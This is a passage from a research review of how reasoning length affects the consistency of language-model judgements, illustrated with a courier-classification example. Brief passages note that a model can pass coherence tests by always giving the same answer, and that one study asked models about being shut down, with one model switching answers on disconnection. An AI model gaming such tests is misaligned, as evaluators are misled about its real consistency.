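Reasoning raised the pass rate for five of the six models, by 17 to 33 percentage points for the GPT-5.4 family. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes preferences more coherent. But the share of comparisons with an upward trend fell for all six models. A model that always chooses the ladder statement, or never does, passes the test without responding to the ladder. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from models making the same choice however good the statement is. Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate in the study, had notably flat curves.

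The test is also strict because each comparison has six steps, so a model that gets 5% of steps wrong, independently, will fail on 26% of comparisons. The prompt for the reasoning runs also told the model to take its time, so reasoning was not the only thing that changed.

### Rule sets

Suppose the delivery company has a code for dealing with contractors, under which it must not fix their hours, require them to work weekends or penalise them for turning down parcels. The courier sets her own hours, so the company hasn't violated the first two rules. The description does not mention penalties, so the right verdict on the third rule is "unsure". The verdict on the whole code should then be "unsure" too, because the facts don't settle whether the company violated the third rule.

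Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, take this principle from a three-valued logic by the mathematician Stephen Kleene. They code "violated" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "not violated" as 0. The verdict on a set of rules $C$ in a scenario $s$ should equal the highest verdict on any one rule $c_i$:

$$Y_C(s) = \max_i Y_{c_i}(s)$$

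For the courier, the highest of 0, 0 and ½ is ½, or "unsure".

In November 2026, Liao and colleagues reported testing six models on 500 conversations between users and AI systems. The models judged each conversation against a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Each model considered every rule in a separate request and then the whole set together. With two rules, the overall verdict contradicted the separate verdicts in roughly 10 to 30% of conversations, depending on the model. With all 57 rules, it did so in 40 to 80%.

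Some of this increase would occur even if the other rules had no influence. If a model wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time when it judges a single rule, it will report at least one in 4% of conversations with two rules and 68% with 57. But the other rules also affect the verdicts. When models were given the full set instead of a single rule, their verdicts changed significantly for 65 to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, and almost always became more lenient. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the AI system suggested a dose and said to try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 reported a violation of the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but reported no violations when given all 57.

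The models were almost perfectly consistent when they wrote the verdicts on individual rules and the overall verdict in a single response. They can therefore combine verdicts correctly, but how they interpret each rule depends on the other rules in the prompt. Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall one reduced inconsistency for three models and increased it for two. The study did not compare the models with reasoning on and off.

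### The law of total probability

Suppose the courier's status depends partly on whether the company penalises her for turning down parcels, which the description leaves out. In separate conversations, a model gives a 40% probability that it does, an 80% probability that she is an employee if it does, and 30% if it doesn't. These answers combine to

$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.5$$

If the model gives 0.7 when asked directly whether she is an employee, the difference, called the residual, is 0.2. The law of total probability says that it should be zero:

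$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

Here $X$ is the event in question and $z$ runs over the possible states of the unknown fact.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran this test on seven models in October 2026, with 1,590 prompts per model. In one type of item, news sources disagree about whether a factory will close, and the model has to infer whether a source is careful or careless from its track record. Some items state every probability, while others use only words such as "usually". In the hardest type, the event is a chain of linked claims, each with its own reports. Potash measured residuals in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probability is near 50%. On this scale, the courier's residual would be 0.85.

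| Model | Reasoning tokens per answer | Average residual | Linked claims, with numbers | Linked claims, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 400 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 500 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16,900 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 7,200 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4,400 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.3 | 6,700 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
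| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1,100 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

Every model was less coherent when the linked claims were stated in words. On simpler items that gave all the numbers, no model's average residual exceeded 0.055, so the models can do the arithmetic. Verbal descriptions alone don't explain the failures, because six of the seven models scored 0.11 or lower on verbal items about which of three faults a machine had. The largest residuals came from items that combined vague evidence with several linked inferences, as the courier's case does.

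Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate instability from incoherence. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average residual, but GLM's residuals mostly scattered around zero from one wording to the next, while Gemini's more often stayed away from zero. Averaging repeated answers would therefore help GLM much more than Gemini.

The amount of reasoning did not predict coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the least, though comparisons between different models are weak evidence. Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within a model, and the wording that led to more reasoning did not make judgements more or less coherent. This comparison uses natural variation in trace length, so it doesn't show what would happen if a tester changed the reasoning effort.

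The residual can help identify inaccurate answers. Depending on the model, answers with a residual above 0.5 were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the true probability as those with a residual of 0.1 or less. Part of this difference is guaranteed, because if two estimates of the same quantity are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth.

### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

An 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40 are both worth $8 on average. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose the more likely prize but put a higher selling price on the chance of the larger one.

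Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern in a preregistered experiment with 28 pairs of gambles. In separate conversations, each model chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each, ten times per question. If $c$ is the share of runs in which the model chooses the likelier prize, and $v$ is the chance that it gives that prize the higher price, the inconsistency rate is

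$$I = c(1-v) + (1-c)v$$

The rate averaged 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Coin tosses on both tasks would give 50%, so these figures alone don't show a systematic conflict. The gap $|c - v|$ is better evidence because it is the smallest disagreement the counts allow. It fell from 34.2% to 27.1%, while coin tosses would produce a gap of about 16% with ten runs per question. Most of the inconsistency was also in one direction, with models choosing the likelier prize but pricing the larger one higher.

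Inconsistency was rare when one gamble was clearly better. It appeared when probability and payoff favoured different gambles, much as the courier's hours and uniform favour different labels. A tester could look for a similar conflict by asking for her label in one conversation and, in others, asking how well each label fits on a scale from 0 to 100. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports this problem in models that grade answers. The answer a model scored higher often lost when the model compared the two directly.

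### When the two cases really do differ

The main objection to these tests is that the cases may differ in a way that justifies the different answers. Suppose a tester adds "she must use her own van" to the courier's description as evidence that she is a contractor, because she bears the cost of the van. The sentence also adds another instruction from the company, which suggests that it controls her work. A model that becomes more inclined to say "employee" may have given more weight to the instruction.

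Filtering the questions in advance can remove many such cases. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded pairs in which the same answer to both questions might be reasonable. As they improved this filter over several rounds, the range of failure rates fell from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%, which suggests that many of the original failures came from flaws in the questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous. Since the best models failed on less than 2% of pairs, ambiguity could explain all of their failures, but not GPT-4o-mini's 13.49% failure rate. The main findings also held for places at nearly the same longitude, where "different continents" is a weaker justification. Letting models answer "N/A" reduced most models' failure rates only slightly.

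It also helps to ask the tested model to compare the two cases directly. In Ajayi and colleagues' study, the models put pairs of ladder steps in the intended order 91 to 99% of the time. If a model ranks step five above step four but chooses step five less often against the same alternative, its choices contradict its own ranking. The researchers also checked for unintended differences between steps. Of the 146 original ladders, 9 passed this check, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept inconclusive ladders that passed their other checks.

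A verdict on one rule may properly change when the other rules in the set are considered. Courts read a statute as a whole, and a rule to "be thorough" can reasonably soften a rule to "be concise". When models judged a rule separately, Liao and colleagues therefore included any other rule it explicitly mentioned. They also repeated the test with an explicit ranking of the rules, and included the higher-ranking rules in the separate judgements. This reduced inconsistency for three models and increased it for two, so unstated priorities explain at most part of the inconsistency.

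In the courier example, employment lawyers who haven't seen the model's answers could review each pair of descriptions. If any of them can give a good reason why the added fact might support the opposite classification, the tester should drop the pair or use it only to find weak definitions.

### Passing by always giving the same answer

A model can pass some of these tests by ignoring the case. If it labels every courier a "contractor", it passes every ordered test. If it answers "not violated" for each rule and for the whole code, it passes the rule test. If it gives 50% for every probability, it satisfies both the opposite-question test and the law of total probability. Opposite yes/no questions detect a model that always answers "yes", but they don't detect one that declines to answer.

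Very confident answers can also hide incoherence, because probabilities near 0 or 1 limit how large the residual can be. Potash therefore kept only items where the true probabilities of the event and the unknown fact were between 0.1 and 0.9, and where the unknown fact made a real difference to the event's probability. Li and colleagues compared Jev and Qwen on pairs where both gave similar probabilities, and Jev's error was still much smaller (0.028 compared with 0.257).

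The risk is greater when developers train a model to pass the test. Liao and colleagues trained one of their judges to make its overall verdicts match its verdicts on individual rules, which reduced the share of conversations with inconsistent verdicts from 71% to 38%. They then checked that the judge still used all three verdicts and that only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules had changed. A tester can make a similar check by including some couriers who are clearly employees and some who are clearly contractors, and reporting how often the model tells them apart.

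## Separating the effect of reasoning at all from the effect of reasoning longer

Studies reach different conclusions about whether reasoning makes labels more stable, partly because they make different comparisons. Some turn reasoning on, some increase the amount requested, and some only compare long traces with short ones.

### Four comparisons

A between-model comparison runs a reasoning model and a different ordinary model on the same cases, as the clinical coding study did. It can show which model repeats its labels more often but not why, because the models also differ in training, size or default settings.

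A same-weights comparison runs one model with reasoning on and off, as the five-model moral study did. If the prompt and sampling settings stay the same, any difference beyond the noise floor comes from the reasoning. The result applies only to the amount of reasoning the model happened to do, so it doesn't show whether reasoning longer would help or hurt.

An effort comparison runs one model at several effort settings. It is the best comparison available for flagship models whose reasoning can't be turned off, and it matches a choice that users face. But it can't show what would happen without reasoning, and a higher setting may not produce more reasoning.

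A natural-length comparison repeats one case at one setting and compares the runs that happened to have long traces with those that had short ones. Because nobody assigned the lengths, it can show that trace length predicts unstable labels, but not that it causes them. Suppose the model labels the courier an "employee" within 300 tokens when it starts with her uniform, but goes back and forth for 3,000 tokens when it starts with her hours. Labels will be more divided among the long traces, but cutting those traces short wouldn't make her hours any easier to weigh. Some studies compare trace lengths across different cases, which adds another problem because harder cases tend to produce both longer traces and more errors.

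Correlations between bias and the natural length of reasoning traces can mislead. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies estimation questions on which a model's own values can pull its answer towards one side of a threshold. For Claude Opus 4.7, longer traces were associated with less bias on eight of nine questions. But most models also wrote longer traces when their first estimate fell on the "bad" side of the threshold. The first estimate could therefore explain both the length and the bias, and the paper warns against concluding that longer reasoning prevents bias.

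### Asking for more reasoning and getting it

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) logged how many tokens four reasoning models used under different limits. Kraishan sent the requests through OpenRouter, which forwards them to many providers.

| Token limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
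| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within its reasoning limits but used far less than the higher ones allowed. GPT-5.1 accepts only an effort level, and all three positive limits led to the same amount of reasoning. The limits had no effect on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which reasoned even when the limit was zero. A tester who plotted GPT-5.1's stability against the requested limit would get a flat line across the positive limits and might wrongly conclude that extra reasoning makes no difference. Testers can avoid this mistake by logging the tokens used.

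Kraishan's main experiment tested whether reasoning protects judgements from irrelevant details. Each of 30 management scenarios came in two versions that differed only in something that shouldn't matter, such as an arbitrary number or whether outcomes were described as losses or gains. This tests stability without requiring a correct answer. The models answered each version ten times on a 7- or 11-point scale, and the score was the difference between the two versions' average answers, as a fraction of the scale.

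Reasoning did not make the models' answers more stable under the irrelevant change. Averaged over four model families, the change moved the reasoning models' answers by 0.031 more than the non-reasoning models' (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). For GPT-5.1, which was tested with the same weights in both conditions, the average shift was 0.299 with reasoning on and 0.243 with it off, but this difference was not reliable. No model's answers shifted reliably less as it used more tokens.

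Kraishan did not subtract a noise floor, so a mode with more random variation would look more easily swayed. The token ranges were also narrow, since Claude never averaged more than about 800 on a scenario.

### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models go wrong in a consistent way or a haphazard one. They split a model's error on a question into two parts. The bias term measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and the variance measures how much single answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

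$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose a tribunal has ruled that the courier is an employee, and a model gives that label in 40% of runs. Write "employee" as (1, 0) and "contractor" as (0, 1), so that the model's average answer is (0.4, 0.6). Using squared error,

$$\text{bias}^2 = (1-0.4)^2 + (0-0.6)^2 = 0.72$$

$$\text{variance} = 0.4 \times 0.72 + 0.6 \times 0.32 = 0.48$$

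The total error is 1.20, and error-incoherence is 0.48/1.20, or 0.4. A better model that outputs "employee" in 80% of runs has a bias term of 0.08 and a variance of 0.32, so its error-incoherence is 0.32/0.40, or 0.8.

The better model is also more stable. With two labels, the variance equals the pairwise flip rate, so two of its runs disagree 32% of the time, compared with 48% for the weaker model. Yet its error-incoherence is twice as high, because for any single two-label case, error-incoherence equals the share of runs that are correct. A rise in error-incoherence can therefore mean that a model has stopped being consistently wrong, which most users would welcome.

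### What longer reasoning did to error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, programming problems, and questions about how an AI would behave in situations such as being shut down. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. On the science and general-knowledge questions, the examples in the prompt also changed between runs, so the variance includes some sensitivity to the prompt. The main results use a measure based on log-probabilities, but squared error gave the same pattern.

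Questions whose traces were longer on average had higher error-incoherence. This comparison is across questions, and the team notes that those with long traces were also harder.

The natural-length comparison removes that problem. The team split each science question's answers at the median trace length. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. The answers from longer runs were therefore probably more scattered in absolute terms, not just relative to total error. Programming tasks showed the same pattern when the team split runs by the number of actions taken.

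The study linked longer reasoning with more scatter in one comparison, but in the effort comparison, larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Larger budgets also raised accuracy. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more room to go back and correct errors, but providers don't publish how their budgets work.

In the study, averaging several answers (ensembling) reduced error-incoherence much more predictably. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. For the model that outputs "employee" 40% of the time, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and error-incoherence from 0.4 to about 0.14. The average would still favour "contractor", so ensembling would produce the wrong label more consistently.

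Bigger models were not consistently more coherent. As the Qwen3 models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Accuracy improved on both. In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a procedure for finding a function's minimum, and bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew.

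One result doesn't depend on there being a correct answer, so it is closer to the courier's case. For the questions about AI behaviour, the team removed the answer options, converted each free-form answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how much the answers varied. Answers generally varied more on questions with longer traces. In an extreme case the team picked out from the multiple-choice version, Sonnet 4 switched between two options about being disconnected on almost every run. The link between trace length and variation again comes from comparing different questions, so it doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the variation.

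### Whether wrong answers become more alike

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared answers produced by the same model weights with and without reasoning. Eight set-ups each answered 1,171 mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems eight times, giving 74,944 answers. Four of the set-ups were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with reasoning on and off and the sampling settings unchanged. The other four were models with no matched counterpart.

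The study's collision index is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If $n$ of a model's answers to a problem are wrong, and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

$C$ is the pairwise agreement formula applied only to wrong answers. Suppose five of eight answers are wrong, with three giving 12 and two giving 15. Four of the ten pairs match, so $C$ is 0.4. The table shows the average $C$ over all problems with at least two wrong answers. The last column repeats the comparison on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers.

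| Problem set | Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Difference | Difference, same problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (open answer) | 8B | 0.509 | 0.379 | +0.130 | +0.084 |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.487 | 0.297 | +0.190 | +0.156 |
| AIME (open answer) | 8B | 0.263 | 0.141 | +0.122 | +0.134 |
| AIME | 32B | 0.193 | 0.096 | +0.097 | +0.095 |
| AMC (open answer) | 8B | 0.253 | 0.218 | +0.035 | +0.135 |
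| AMC | 32B | 0.594 | 0.163 | +0.431 | Too few problems |
| GPQA-Diamond (4 options) | 8B | 0.771 | 0.650 | +0.121 | +0.129 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.744 | 0.609 | +0.135 | +0.097 |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 8B | 0.748 | 0.601 | +0.147 | +0.124 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.771 | 0.590 | +0.181 | +0.088 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on. On the open-answer sets, reasoning also reduced the number of different answers. Qwen3-8B gave 339 distinct answers to MATH-500 with reasoning on and 522 with it off.

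The last column matters because reasoning made the models more accurate. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave two or more wrong answers to 25 problems with reasoning on and to 117 with it off. Those 25 could simply be problems with a tempting mistake, but the difference was still positive in all nine comparisons that had enough shared problems.

All ten comparisons go in the same direction, but four of their confidence intervals include zero, as do five of the nine on shared problems, which makes the evidence less decisive. Althoubi's p-value of 0.001 assumes that the ten comparisons are independent, although they come from two sizes of one model family answering the same problems. Althoubi acknowledges that they are not fully independent and relies more on the consistent direction. The direction is convincing for Qwen3, but other model families might behave differently.

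### Consequences for majority votes

A majority vote works best when wrong answers scatter, since they then rarely outnumber the right one, so it should help less when errors are concentrated. On MATH-500, going from one answer to a vote of eight cut the error rate by about a quarter, both for the four reasoning set-ups and for the others. Accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning set-ups and 3.5 points for the others, but the reasoning set-ups were already about 96% accurate, so their smaller gain doesn't show that concentrated errors weakened the vote.

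Althoubi explains this by two effects that roughly cancel. Reasoning made errors more alike, but it also left fewer problems on which the model was mostly wrong. With the same weights, the model got fewer than half its answers right on 14% of problems with reasoning on and 37% with it off. When only a minority of answers were right, the vote found the right one less often with reasoning on (7% versus 13% for Qwen3-8B, and 15% versus 20% for Qwen3-32B). There were few such problems, so this last difference is only suggestive.

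Agreement was also a slightly weaker sign of a correct answer with reasoning on. Outside MATH-500, ranking Qwen3-8B's answers by agreement put a correct one above a wrong one about 81% of the time with reasoning on and 87% with it off. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 83% and 89%. Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers on eight set-ups and five problem sets, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests.

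### Why neither measure fits the courier

With two labels there is only one wrong answer, so any two wrong answers match and the collision index is always 1, regardless of how reasoning affects the model's answers. A majority vote also can't find the right label if fewer than half the runs gave it. Adding a third category such as "agency worker" makes the index informative, but only if the tester knows which label is correct.

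Error-incoherence also requires a correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues assume that every question has one and that the reference labels contain no errors. If a model outputs "employee" in 40% of runs, its error-incoherence is 0.4 if the tribunal ruled "employee" and 0.6 if it ruled "contractor", although the model's behaviour is identical in both cases. When either ruling would be defensible, error-incoherence therefore depends partly on which tribunal heard the case.

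The variance is still usable because it doesn't depend on the correct label. For a truly ambiguous case, a tester should therefore report the flip rate and each label's share at each reasoning setting, and leave out error-incoherence and the collision index.

### More effort on legal questions

A study of German employment contracts comes closest to the courier's case. Wardas (2026), in *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash classify contract clauses by legality, and varied the reasoning effort. More effort made the classifications worse. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, had the best macro-averaged F1 score, at 0.60. (F1 combines how many of the cases given a label deserve it with how many of the deserving cases get it, and macro-averaging gives each category equal weight.)

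Wardas attributes the decline to models reading ambiguous terms too critically, not to poor legal understanding or a failure to follow instructions. Suppose a contract lets the delivery company change a courier's area "where reasonable". A model might accept the clause on its ordinary reading after a short trace, but reject it after a longer one that lists all the unreasonable changes the words could permit.

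GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 differ in more than reasoning, so GPT-4.1's lead doesn't show that reasoning was the cause. The decline in agreement with reference labels as reasoning effort increases is better evidence. But both results measure agreement with those labels, not stability. A model that becomes stricter at each effort level could still give every clause the same label on every run. Some of the stricter readings might also be defensible, so part of the decline could reflect a different standard rather than worse judgement.

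A companion study, *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas, 2026), again found that reasoning models had lower precision than GPT-4.1 when classifying clauses. Lower precision usually means more false alarms, which fits the explanation that reasoning models are over-critical. The reasoning models were better at rewriting clauses without unnecessary changes, so their tendency to examine every word may help with rewriting but hurt classification.

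Other legal studies also conflict. *ContractEval* (2025) tested several Qwen3 models on identifying risky passages in commercial contracts, using the same weights with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on noticeably lowered F1 for the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. *BenGER* (2026) reports a small gain on questions about German legal doctrine, where a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 67.3 out of 100 and a non-reasoning version 63.3. Those two versions share a base model, but their developers trained them separately, and another model graded the answers. The tasks also differ, since a longer argument may earn marks in an answer about doctrine but add irrelevant passages to a list of clauses.

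*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) tests models on reasoning from precedent. Every model could identify the surface differences between two cases, but accuracy ranged from 11% to 34% when the task was to find all the legally significant differences. The models also used more reasoning on the questions they got wrong. This doesn't show that less reasoning would have produced better answers, because the comparison is between different questions, and harder questions could cause both the longer reasoning and the errors.

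Trace length is also a poor predictor of whether an individual answer is correct. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), traces were longer on average for wrong answers than for correct ones, on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. But the correlation between length and correctness on the ambiguous questions was only −0.16, so length accounted for less than 3% of the variation in correctness.

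### Distracting details and forced reasoning

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports an effort comparison and a natural-length comparison on the same tasks. The simplest task is to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange along with irrelevant statements about probabilities. The answer is always two. For the natural-length comparison, each model answered every question five times, and the researchers ranked the five answers by length.

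Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with little or no reasoning to between 85 and 90% with the most, and the drop appeared both when the researchers raised the reasoning budget and when they compared traces whose length varied naturally. With five irrelevant statements in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was about 70% for its naturally shortest traces and 30% for its longest, but it showed no such drop when the researchers raised the budget. A tester with only the natural-length figures might have cut R1's budget for no benefit. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable as its reasoning effort rose, and it improved on a version of the task with irrelevant computer code.

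In their traces, the models tried to use everything in the prompt, sometimes considered the simple answer, and then returned to the distraction, which may be why reasoning can hurt here. A long note about the courier's van could similarly distract a model looking for facts to weigh. In another task, predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led some models to rely on plausible but misleading features. Adding solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this.

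Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. The models they tested also date from 2025, so newer ones may be harder to distract. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports a related result, that extended reasoning was associated with abandoning correct answers.

Forcing a model to continue past its normal stopping point differs from raising its effort setting, because at a higher setting the model still stops on its own. Ghosal and colleagues tested forced extension in *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025). According to Althoubi's summary, it lowered accuracy and increased the entropy of the answers (how spread out they were), which had been only 0.02 at the normal stopping point on MATH-500. This is a reason not to add "wait" repeatedly to a courier trace that has already reached a verdict, but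 it doesn't show that a provider's "high" setting has the same effect.

### Trace length and the order of the options

Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) reports that, within a reasoning model, this bias was stronger on multiple-choice questions with longer traces. According to NeuronFeed's summary of the study, the full-size DeepSeek-R1 had a bias score of 0.019 overall and 0.071 on the quarter of questions with the longest traces. Difficulty could again explain this, since a model that can't work out the answer may default to its preferred position.

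In another experiment from the study, the researchers cut traces from a 7-billion-parameter model at different points and had it continue from there. Continuations from early points shifted to the model's preferred position 16% of the time, compared with 32% from late points. This result is better evidence than a correlation would be that the pull towards that position builds up during a trace. But the figures come from one small model, and the text before a late cut may already have favoured the option in that position.

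Other studies found that reasoning reduces position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the performance of reasoning models depended less on where the relevant document appeared in the prompt than that of ordinary models. However, this study compared different models, and it tested the position of a document, not the order of two labels. The small Qwen3 judges described earlier are better evidence, because they kept their verdict more often with reasoning on when two answers were swapped.

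*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for four small models asked to explain their reasoning before choosing. The estimated position bias grew sharply for three of them and changed direction for Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3 judges were looking for an accepted answer, whereas economic preferences have no correct one. Reasoning may reduce position bias when it gives the model a better basis for choosing, but not when the options are close. If so, testers should always vary the order of "employee" and "contractor", even with reasoning on.

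### How far the results fit together

Some of the apparent contradictions arise because the studies make different comparisons. Althoubi found that turning reasoning on makes wrong answers more alike, while Hägele and colleagues found more scatter in longer runs at a fixed setting. Both findings can be true, perhaps because reasoning usually leads a model to one of a few verdicts and the unusually long traces come from runs that have not converged on one. The slight fall in error-incoherence at larger budgets and the scatter after forced continuation fit this explanation, but no study has tested it directly.

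Results also conflict across legal tasks, where reasoning lowered scores on contract clauses but raised them on legal doctrine. The studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. There is also much less evidence on judgement cases than on exam questions. The same-weights comparisons of moral verdicts and management scenarios found small or undetectable effects, and some of the models tested wrote very short reasoning traces.

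A direct test would run one model on cases where experts disagree, with reasoning off and at two or more effort levels. It would keep the prompt and temperature fixed, run each case at least ten times per setting, and log the tokens used. The tester could then compare flip rates between settings to measure the effect of reasoning, and use trace lengths within a setting only to look for warning signs.

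## How a chain of reasoning settles an unclear case

When a model labels the courier an "employee" in one run and a "contractor" in the next, reading the two traces may not be enough to explain the difference. The first sentences of a trace might determine how the rest interprets her case, the model might assume a fact that the description lacks, or it might keep reconsidering a point it had settled. It might also be biased towards one answer from the start and use the trace to justify it. Researchers can test most of these explanations by rerunning a trace from the middle.

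### Cutting a trace and sampling new endings

The method, called resampling, starts from a finished trace. The tester cuts it after sentence $t$, has the model continue from there many times, and records the share of continuations that reach the original answer. With $x$ for the case, $c_{\le t}$ for the first $t$ sentences and $y^*$ for the original label, this share estimates

$$s_t = P(y = y^* \mid x, c_{\le t})$$

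Here is an invented example for a courier trace that ended in "employee":

| Last sentence before the cut | Continuations ending in "employee" |
|---|---|
| None (the model starts afresh) | 45 of 100 |
| "She sets her own hours." | 38 of 100 |
| "But she must wear the company's uniform." | 49 of 100 |
| "The uniform is a form of control by the employer." | 86 of 100 |
| "She can't send a substitute either." | 91 of 100 |

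The share jumps after the step in the trace that classifies the uniform as control by the employer. The description included the uniform from the start, so the shift in the verdict came from this interpretation rather than from a new fact. The earlier rise from 38% to 49% could be chance, because the difference between two such shares has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* that, among traces that end in the correct answer, the average share never falls from one step to the next. The same argument works for any label used to select the traces. If a tester picks only traces that ended in "employee", the average share has to climb from 45% to nearly 100%, so the useful information is at which steps it climbs.

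A model that resumes its reasoning after a cut may write the same sentence again. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared continuations that followed a sentence with continuations in which the model wrote something different in its place. The study used 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten mathematics problems. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step changed the final answer more than sentences that gave recalled facts or calculations.

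A method that uses less compute cuts the trace off and prompts the model to answer immediately. This method made calculations look most important, because it doesn't account for an earlier plan that had already made them almost inevitable. Resampling avoids this problem but takes a lot of compute, since the traces averaged 144 sentences and 100 continuations from each sentence means about 14,400 per trace. Resampling also works only with an open model that will continue from a cut trace.

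### Early commitment

If the early words of a trace largely determine its answer, $s_t$ should move far from its starting value within a few sentences, in different directions on different runs, and rarely return.

In the experiment closest to the courier's case, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025, *Thought Branches*) had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. They chose eight prompts on which the model's answer varied between runs, with "yes" in 46% of runs on average. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, continued each trace once from every sentence, and grouped the sentences by meaning. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified were among those with the strongest effect towards "no". Mentioning a strength unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often hurt the candidate's chances too. The considerations a trace happens to raise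 can therefore change the decision in a split case, though this doesn't show that the earliest ones matter most.

The evidence on when the reasoning settles the answer is weaker. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a model's first reasoning step is wrong, its final answer usually is too, but a hard question could cause both errors. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) scores the answer options at five points in a trace and finds the point from which the eventual wrong answer stays in the lead. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, the wrong answer was in the lead to stay by the midpoint in 34% of errors. One of the five points is before any reasoning, so the figure can include answers that the model favoured from the start.

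Inserting errors into traces is a more direct test, but the results conflict. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), 33.5% of early errors carried through to the answer, compared with 22.5% of late ones. But when problems had three or four steps left, late errors carried through about as often as early ones, and the paper considers difficulty the dominant factor. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) finds the reverse in arithmetic, where a wrong operator reduced accuracy by 70% at the earliest position tested and by 81% in the final step. It attributes this to models often correcting early mistakes. A courier trace may contain no mistake to correct, because reading the uniform as control is defensible. Early commitment could therefore be stronger on ambiguous cases, but experiments that insert errors can't establish that.

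A model can also commit to an answer gradually, without a turning point. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B", made a model more likely to give the hinted wrong answer. For each question, they chose a trace that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They put the opening of that trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The more of the trace they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The word "wait" also appeared 30% less often in hinted traces, so the hint seems to have made the model reconsider less often.

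### Assumptions the facts do not contain

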